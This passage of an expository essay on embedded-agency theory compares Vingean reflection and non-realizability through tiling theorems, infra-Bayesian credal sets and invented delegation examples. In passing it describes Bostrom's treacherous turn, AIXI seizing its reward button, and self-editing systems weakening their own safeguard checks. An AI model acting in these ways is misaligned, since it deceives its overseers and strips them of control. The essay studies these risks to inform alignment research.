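1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the controller will open gate three on Tuesday anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action without rewiring and a Tuesday action.
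3. The best combination is worth no more than the best Monday action together with "whatever my decision rule picks on Tuesday".
4. The controller already knows that its rule will pick Tuesday's action, so line 3 describes what it expects if it leaves itself alone.
5. So rewiring is never strictly better.

As the Vingean principle requires, the controller doesn't need to know what it will do on Tuesday. But line 3 is a strong assumption, because the controller must value its unknown choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single decision and don't force further modifications.

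### The trouble with a first opinion

Demski and colleagues want to replace the assumption in line 3 with a theory of agents that are uncertain about their own computations, and they begin with logical induction. Logical induction is hard to combine with updateless decision theory because an updateless agent acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so commitments based on them aren't worth keeping.

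Demski and colleagues would instead like an agent to act on the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to. They compare these results to practice flips in a variant of Omega's bet where the coin has an unknown bias. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them, and pay only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the flips it did see make no difference, and it should pay as it would with a fair coin.

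Another obstacle is that an updateless agent has to assign probabilities to everything it might come to believe. On any given day, an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its beliefs to such statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this change and a few further consistency conditions would lead to a better tiling theorem, though they expect it to be "still woefully unrealistic".

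*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace the assumption in line 3 with an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns. Its argument relies on some of the same conjectured conditions, so it is better read as a proposal than a solution. Its learning method comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which each hypothesis recommends an option and specifies a reward, and the agent keeps testing whether the reward arrives.

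### Learning about programs by running them

Kosoy's metacognitive agents learn about computation by running programs on a computer in their environment. Their hypotheses are credal sets over "counterpossible" worlds, each of which assigns an output to every program. Most of these worlds are mathematically impossible, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't tell which ones.

Suppose that on day n the slot machine pays for the left lever if program number n outputs 1, and for the right lever if it outputs 0. A very small agent can hold this rule as an exact hypothesis about the machine. But an exact hypothesis about the computer would have to give the output of any program the agent might run. No computable hypothesis can do this, by Turing's result on the halting problem. Kosoy therefore regards the setting as non-realizable even when the outside world is realizable.

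A real computer stops after a limited time, so a hypothesis could in principle predict its output by running the same program. But irreflexivity would rule out that hypothesis for any agent with less computing power than the computer.

Partial hypotheses can still be true. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that any program of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0, otherwise ..." outputs 0. Kosoy conjectures that an agent can always learn more in this way, because every true partial hypothesis has a more detailed true version that the agent could not reach just by adding a finite list of observed outputs. She thinks this is very probable but has not proved it.

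Kosoy's benchmark for such an agent's regret is the reward that an agent could guarantee by making good use of the computer, which in this case is a coin on every day when the program finishes in time. This benchmark lies between two others. One could remove the programs from the hypothesis and judge the agent only on how the machine responds to it, but the benchmark would then be very low, because without the programs' outputs no fixed sequence of pulls guarantees a single coin. At the other extreme, a logically omniscient player would collect a coin every day, including days when the program needs a thousand years to finish.

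Kosoy also hopes that metacognition will help with traps. An agent can't safely test which lever jams the machine, but it can run its own forecasts as programs, where a mistake won't jam the machine, and look for patterns in them, such as a simple rule that picks out safe actions. This helps only if the agent's beliefs already contain such a pattern, or come to contain one in time.

### Learning how to learn

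In 2023 Kosoy presented a short formalization of recursive self-improvement within this framework. It is about an agent whose discoveries improve its later learning:

1. Every hypothesis comes with a prior over more detailed versions of itself. This prior guides what the agent should learn next if the hypothesis is true.
2. A program represents the prior. What the prior contains is therefore a fact about a program's output, and the agent may not yet know it.
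3. The agent can adopt the belief "whatever this program represents is true" without spelling out what that is. Kosoy calls the resulting hypothesis a metahypothesis.
4. Every metahypothesis must belong to the agent's hypothesis class and be at most moderately more complex than the hypothesis it came from.
5. The agent must have low regret over the whole class, under a bound that may depend on the attached priors.

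Line 3 looks circular because what the program represents depends on which counterpossible world is real, and the belief is about which world is real. Kosoy deals with this by looking for beliefs that agree with what they imply about the program. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such belief exists. These beliefs form a closed convex set, and so a credal set, which is what the agent needs for a hypothesis.

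A student who becomes convinced that a textbook is reliable before reading it is in a similar position. The student doesn't know what chapter nine contains but already has a reason to study it and build on it. Line 4 makes the process recursive. Metahypotheses are ordinary members of the class, so they have attached priors of their own, and the agent can repeatedly improve how it learns.

The formalization is a definition, and Kosoy doesn't give an algorithm that satisfies it. It describes a single agent whose learning improves, so it doesn't include a separate successor that might act on its own goals.

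## Are the two difficulties the same?

On the equivalence reading, lacking a true hypothesis about the world and being unable to foresee a smarter successor's choices are the same problem. A single case with one difficulty but not the other would refute this. The case can be invented, because the claim is that each difficulty logically implies the other.

### Four invented successors

In each of these illustrations, a parent agent has to decide whether to hand a task to a successor.

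Suppose a route planner, the parent, has an hour to find a short round trip through 60 towns. It knows all the distances, and it has the complete source code of a much faster planner that it could start instead. The parent has nothing left to observe, and its only hypothesis about the towns and the faster planner is exactly true. But working through the code would take it far longer than an hour, so it can't tell even which town the faster planner will visit first, and it has to trust that planner if it starts it.

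Now suppose a controller presses a green button every morning. If anyone types a number into its keypad, it runs a long calculation on that number, and the result determines whether it presses green or red the next day. The parent can't do the calculation, and each of its hypotheses gives the wrong result for some numbers. None of them describes the controller's whole policy, so the setting is non-realizable. But they all predict that the controller presses green as long as nobody uses the keypad, and nobody ever does, so the parent foresees every press without taking anything on trust.

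Suppose the controller also has a lamp that blinks in a pattern no program can produce. The parent's hypotheses are then wrong about something it sees every day, but the green button is as predictable as before. So the example still works if a keypad nobody touches shouldn't count, as a sceptic could object.

The coin flipper, a simpler machine, takes an option worth 0.9 if a coin lands heads and one worth 0.5 if it lands tails. The parent knows that the coin is fair. It can't foresee the choice, but its hypothesis is true and it can calculate that handing over is worth 0.7. The successor doesn't reason, so the parent has no reasoning to trust.

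The remaining successor is a sealed box containing a computer a thousand times faster than the parent. The parent doesn't have the successor's code, and no program the parent could run in time would match the successor's choices. Here the parent's prior leaves out the truth, and the parent would also have to rely on reasoning it can't follow.

| Successor | Can the parent write down the truth? | Can it calculate what the truth predicts in time? | Does it need Vingean trust? |
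|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green-button controller | No | No | No |
| Coin flipper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed box | No | No | Yes |

Whether either difficulty implies the other depends on what it takes for a prior to contain the truth. If writing down an exact hypothesis is enough, neither implies the other. The route planner's parent still needs Vingean trust even though its prior contains the truth. The controller's parent needs no such trust, although the truth is missing from its prior.

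If realizability also requires that the parent can calculate the true hypothesis's predictions in time, the route planner becomes non-realizable too. Under this definition, every case that needs Vingean trust is non-realizable. A parent that can calculate those predictions either foresees the successor's choice or knows its exact odds, as with the coin, so it can work out for itself what handing over is worth. If it has several such hypotheses and doesn't know which is true, it can average their predictions, which is ordinary uncertainty. But the controller is still non-realizable and doesn't need Vingean trust. So even under the definition most favourable to equivalence, the cases that need Vingean trust are only a subset of the non-realizable ones.

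Agents that rewrite themselves may often be in the route planner's position. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a system that can fully modify itself and chooses its edits by evaluating its own simulated behaviour must be able to produce its complete source code, as a quine does. Such a system has an exact description of itself but may not have time to work out what an edited version would do.

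### Special case or separate problem?

Kosoy has come closest to publicly claiming that the two difficulties are the same. In her 2021 interview on AXRP, she said that self-improvement leads very quickly to non-realizability, and that reflection can be viewed as "a special case of non-realizability", so infra-Bayesianism can help with it. Her argument from irreflexivity depends on the stricter definition, under which the agent must be able to run a hypothesis. It also supports only the claim that reflection falls under non-realizability, since a special case can have features that the general problem lacks.

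Kosoy returned to the subject in episode 14 of AXRP (2022), which was about infra-Bayesian physicalism. In that theory, an agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, and the agent looks for where its own source code is running in it. When asked whether physicalism would help with self-improvement, she said that at least the initial investigation didn't need it. Questions about building a smarter agent were "already covered by infra-Bayesianism, plus Turing reinforcement learning, in some sense". Turing reinforcement learning gives an infra-Bayesian agent a computer to run programs on, which makes it much like the metacognitive agents she described in 2023.

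She explained that an agent that can deal with non-realizability and can also reason about computations can reason about a smarter successor. If the two difficulties were the same, the ability to deal with non-realizability would be enough. Kosoy thinks the two abilities overlap, because infra-Bayesianism already handles logical uncertainty to some extent. For example, the route planner's parent could use a credal set that leaves the planner's output open, then keep only the distributions in which the output is a particular route, to see what would follow. The same tool therefore applies to a missing fact and to an unfinished calculation, which supports a close connection between the two difficulties but doesn't show that they are the same.

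Gelb's claim in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that self-modification always makes a setting non-realizable is containment again.

Demski and Garrabrant warn readers not to take their separation of realizability from Vingean reflection too seriously. They describe their four main topics as "different subproblems of the same unified concept of *embedded agency*". In their view, both difficulties arise because the agent is a small part of its world. None of these authors argues that solving one would solve the other.

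### A successor that will choose well somehow

The best argument that non-realizability has replaced Vingean reflection is based more on the tools than on the definitions. With a credal set, a parent can believe that its successor will pick some option worth at least v without believing anything about which one.

Suppose three closed doors hide prizes worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The parent considers every arrangement of the prizes equally likely, so any door it opens is worth (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6 on average. It could instead let a successor with better sensors and a faster processor choose, though it has no idea which door the successor would open.

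If the parent's credal set contains every way the successor might choose, the worst member is a successor that always finds the prize worth 0.1. Handing over is then worth 0.1 in the worst case, which is less than 0.6, so the parent refuses.

Adding the constraint that the successor always picks a prize worth at least v = 0.8 removes every distribution that gives the 0.1 prize any chance. In the worst remaining case, the successor always picks the 0.8 prize. Handing over is therefore worth at least 0.8, so the parent delegates even though it still can't name the door.

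The constraint doesn't have to be so strict. If the successor picks a prize worth at least 0.8 with probability at least p, the worst case is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p,

which is higher than 0.6 if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent. The parent might instead give weight p to the strict constraint and the rest to the hypothesis that anything may happen. The calculation is the same, so it would delegate if it gave the constraint more than 71 percent of its weight.

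The belief "whatever the successor picks is worth at least 0.8" has the form that Vingean reflection requires, because it obeys the quantifier rule that Yudkowsky reports from tiling theory. The minimum in the infra-Bayesian formula lets the agent base a decision on this belief. Here, a method designed for missing hypotheses performs a task that the proof-based agents were designed for.

But a Bayesian parent could also delegate. If it thought the successor was equally likely to pick the 0.9 and 0.8 prizes, it would value the handover at 0.85 and delegate. With a credal set, the parent doesn't have to invent those odds, which is useful if somebody could exploit them, as Omega exploited Bob's. In both formalisms, though, the parent delegates because it rules out the successor picking the 0.1 prize, or at least considers it unlikely. The example would be much more impressive if the theory also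 explained how the parent could come to know this about the successor.

### What could justify the constraint

The parent might try to prove it. Suppose the successor's code makes it open a door only after proving that the prize is worth at least 0.8. If the successor uses the parent's own theory, the Löbian obstacle prevents the parent from concluding that the prize really is worth that much. Restricted designs, such as giving the successor a weaker theory, still work, but the credal set doesn't help with the proof.

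Proof is one way to check a successor before switching it on. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study what any automatic check could achieve, including test suites, reward models and programs that review code. They call such a check a gate. A gate receives the complete code of the current agent and of a proposed replacement, and it must always finish and either accept or reject the replacement. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

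The proof needs only a very simple notion of improvement. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current agent outputs 0, so it scores 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself, and then does as follows:

- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0, so it was no improvement.
- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so it was an improvement.

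The gate is wrong either way. The replacement treats the gate just as the predicting slot machine treats the player.

Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. If such a gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate its exact probability of accepting, and accept whenever this was above one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist.

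It also doesn't help to require only that a search return some improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one. The list might consist of one proposal that runs the search and does the opposite of what the result implies, followed by copies of the current agent. If the search returns the first proposal, that proposal is not an improvement. If it doesn't, the proposal is an improvement that the search missed.

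The theorem supports the lesson of the route planner. The gate has the replacement's full code, so no description is missing, but it still can't sort good successors from bad. Moser and colleagues don't show that trust is always unjustified, though. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor, and a less extreme gate could accept successors it has good evidence for while rejecting some good ones. The parent at the three doors only needs a reason to trust one successor, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

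Real gates usually run the replacement for a limited time on a limited number of proposals. Moser and colleagues show that an exhaustive check then finds an improvement whenever there is one, but only as measured by the limited test. They also construct a chain of replacements in which each step raises the test score but lowers the true score. For example, suppose the dam's owners test each new gate controller on one simulated year. Each version passes because it wastes less water in that year than the one before, but it also lets more silt build up behind the dam, which will jam the gates in the tenth year.

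### Learning to trust by trying

The parent could also let the successor play and watch the results. This works well if the doors are reset every day and the parent can take the choice back. Suppose the parent delegates until the successor first finds the 0.1 prize, then goes back to choosing for itself. Compared with its own play, it gains at least 0.2 on each good day and loses 0.5 on the one bad day. It can therefore never end up more than 0.5 behind, and after three good days it will be ahead even if the fourth is bad.

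It can also estimate how reliable the successor is. If the successor's chance of a good pick were 5/7 or less, and the same every day regardless of earlier days, nine good picks in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So nine good days are reasonable evidence that delegating is worthwhile.

All of this depends on the handover being repeated and reversible. A permanent handover may be a trap. If the parent has to hand over once, for 1,000 days, and the successor picks the worst prize every time, the parent loses 500 and can do nothing about it.

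Past behaviour can also be a poor guide to later behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant mention Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves as intended during training because it plans to take control once deployed. Such a successor could easily pass a nine-day trial. A credal set that allows this possibility doesn't shrink as good days accumulate, so the parent learns nothing from them.

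Soares and Fallenstein consider even extensive testing insufficient for smarter-than-human systems unless people also have a formal understanding of why the system should work. They give the example of a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) that was used to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features its designers thought relevant would have left out part of the truth, and tests on it would not have revealed this solution. Missing hypotheses are therefore one reason that testing a successor can mislead.

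If neither proof nor experience supports the constraint, the parent can simply assume it. The infra-Bayesian guarantees then hold only if the constraint is true. A designer who writes "the successor picks well" into the prior has decided to trust the successor, without deriving that trust from the mathematics. The assumption may be sensible, like assuming that a calculator adds correctly, but it leaves the question of Vingean reflection unanswered.

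The self-trust theorem for logical inductors may be the closest to a fourth source, because an inductor comes to trust its later beliefs without checking each one. The theorem would support the constraint if the successor were the same inductor after more computing time and if good beliefs about the doors were enough to make the successor open the right one.

### When self-improvement adds too many hypotheses

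Learning theory also points to a problem for self-improving agents that involves neither missing hypotheses nor unforeseeable choices. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a system that learns to classify examples and can modify how it learns. They worry that it may give itself so many hypotheses that it can no longer learn from the data it has.

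One of their examples uses points on a line between −1 and 1. The system labels each point plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's maximum degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign at most once, so it can label any two points in any way, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. Polynomials of degree 9 can produce every labelling of ten points. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, which is 2 for degree 1 and 10 for degree 9.

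A system whose class has a VC dimension of 10 can fit ten random labels perfectly and learn nothing from them. Suppose the true rule is "plus to the right of zero". A polynomial of degree 1 expresses this rule, so it stays in the class however far the system raises the degree, and the setting remains realizable. But with 20 examples and polynomials of degree 50, the system may choose a polynomial that fits all 20 and is wrong in most of the gaps between them.

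Wang and colleagues let a system edit itself only with a formal proof that the edit immediately increases its utility. If utility rewards both a good fit to the current data and greater flexibility, the result can be a disaster even when every proof is correct. The researchers combine all the hypotheses that the system could reach through its own edits into one class. Enough data can be guaranteed to bring the system close to the best hypothesis in that class, whatever process produces the data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension.

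Their remedy, called Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if it passes two checks. The new hypotheses must belong to a class of limited VC dimension fixed in advance. The new version must also beat the old one on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in a measured error rate and τ is the minimum improvement the designers require. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, a version with a measured error rate of 20 percent can be replaced only by one with 15 percent or less. Even if both measurements are off by 2 points in the unfavorable direction, the true error rate still falls by at least 1 point. With high probability, every accepted edit therefore lowers the true error rate.

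This problem differs from non-realizability, in which the hypothesis class is too small. The guarantee compares the system with the best hypothesis in its final class, so it doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The problem also doesn't involve Vingean reflection, because the system can run each new version on the validation data before deciding. Self-modification therefore raises at least one problem that falls under neither difficulty.

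The remedy also has limits when applied to successors. It assumes that all the examples come independently from one fixed source. A successor that acts in the world changes what it will see next, so its validation data can go out of date as soon as it starts acting. The guarantee also lasts only as long as the two checks stay in place. A system that can edit the checks may have a reason to weaken them, so they need protection, and whatever protects them needs protection in turn. Wang and colleagues suggest that every edit to the checks should itself preserve the limit on the combined class, but they don't claim to have solved this regress completely.

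### How far the constraint meets the requirements

A full solution to Vingean reflection has to meet four requirements together. Here is how the parent at the three doors does if it relies on a credal set with the constraint v = 0.8:

| Requirement | Does the credal set meet it? |
|---|---|
| The parent doesn't need an exact prediction | Yes |
| The parent's trust is justified | Only if something else justifies the constraint |
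| The successor keeps the parent's goals and acts on them | The constraint assumes it |
| The parent's kind of approval can be repeated without limit | Not in general |

Part of the requirement that the successor act on its goals is easy. If v refers to reward that must arrive by a fixed date, a line of successors that keeps delaying, as in the button story, violates the constraint. The parent would still need grounds for believing that its successors satisfy it.

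Repeated handovers are a harder case. Suppose each handover produces a good successor with probability at least 95 percent, and one bad successor spoils everything that comes after it. Each parent in the line values its own next handover at 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.765 or more, so it approves. But after seven handovers the chance that nothing has gone wrong may be as low as 0.95^7, or about 70 percent, which lowers the worst-case expected value to 0.59. The original parent can therefore trust six handovers in a row, but with seven it could do worse than if it had kept choosing doors at random.

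The proof-based agent that started from T7 also reached its limit after seven rewrites, but because it had run out of theories, whereas this agent runs out of safety margin. New evidence along the way could restore the margin, but only if a bad successor could still be removed.

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if it wants thinking to happen the way it currently thinks. An agent that judges each successor by its worst case has no obvious reason to want one that also judges by the worst case. It cares about outcomes, and another decision rule might produce better ones. Demski and Garrabrant similarly object that a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer. Quantilizers limit the damage from a mistaken measure of value by choosing at random among, say, the top 1 percent of options from a trusted source. The infra-Bayesian update does keep an agent faithful to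 its plan as it observes more, but in that case it remains the same agent with the same decision rule.

### Goals are a separate matter

The number v measures what a prize is worth to the parent, so a parent that accepts the constraint has already accepted that the successor wants roughly what the parent wants, or at least behaves as if it did.

A successor's goals raise a separate question, because knowing more about the successor doesn't make its goals any better. Suppose the builder of a successor made a sign error in its utility function, so that it always finds the worst prize. The parent has the successor's code, knows about the error and can predict that the prize will be worth 0.1. The parent's hypothesis is true and it doesn't have to take anything on trust, but it still shouldn't delegate.

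A prior that contains the truth can even make things worse. Demski and Garrabrant discuss what AIXI would do if its programmers pressed a reward button whenever they liked its behaviour. AIXI would apply its intelligence to seizing the button, since it would get more reward by controlling the button than by pleasing the programmers. An AIXI whose prior contained the truth would presumably be better at this than one whose prior didn't. They describe a remedy from Daniel Dewey, in which the agent judges the expected outcomes of its plans by its present estimate of what is valuable. A plan to tamper with the measure of value then looks bad by the present measure. This remedy changes what the agent maximizes but not its hypotheses, and somebody still has to specify the goal.

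The difficulty looks much the same from the successor's side. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have consistent goals, may want things that make sense only in a mistaken picture of the world, and may seem to want almost anything if the helper asks the right questions. A sufficiently powerful helper could run an exact model of the toddler faster than real time and know everything the toddler was going to say, but it still wouldn't know what counts as helping. So the larger agent can face the problem even in a realizable setting.

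The problem of missing hypotheses does return when the parent has to choose among successors using an imperfect measure of their quality. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the general difficulty with true values that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and a score that is equally likely to be ten points too high or too low. Suppose the curve is centred on zero and two candidates score 9.5 and −9. True values of 19.5 or −19 are all but impossible, so the true values are almost certainly −0.5 and 1. A parent that simply takes the highest score therefore picks the worse candidate, though it could correct for the errors if it knew how they arise.

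The correction relies on the right hypothesis about the errors, and Demski and Garrabrant note that trusting such an estimate makes sense only if one assumes realizability. They also doubt that any prior could anticipate the flaws in proposals that someone has optimized to look good to that prior. A successor smarter than its parent would be well placed to produce such proposals.
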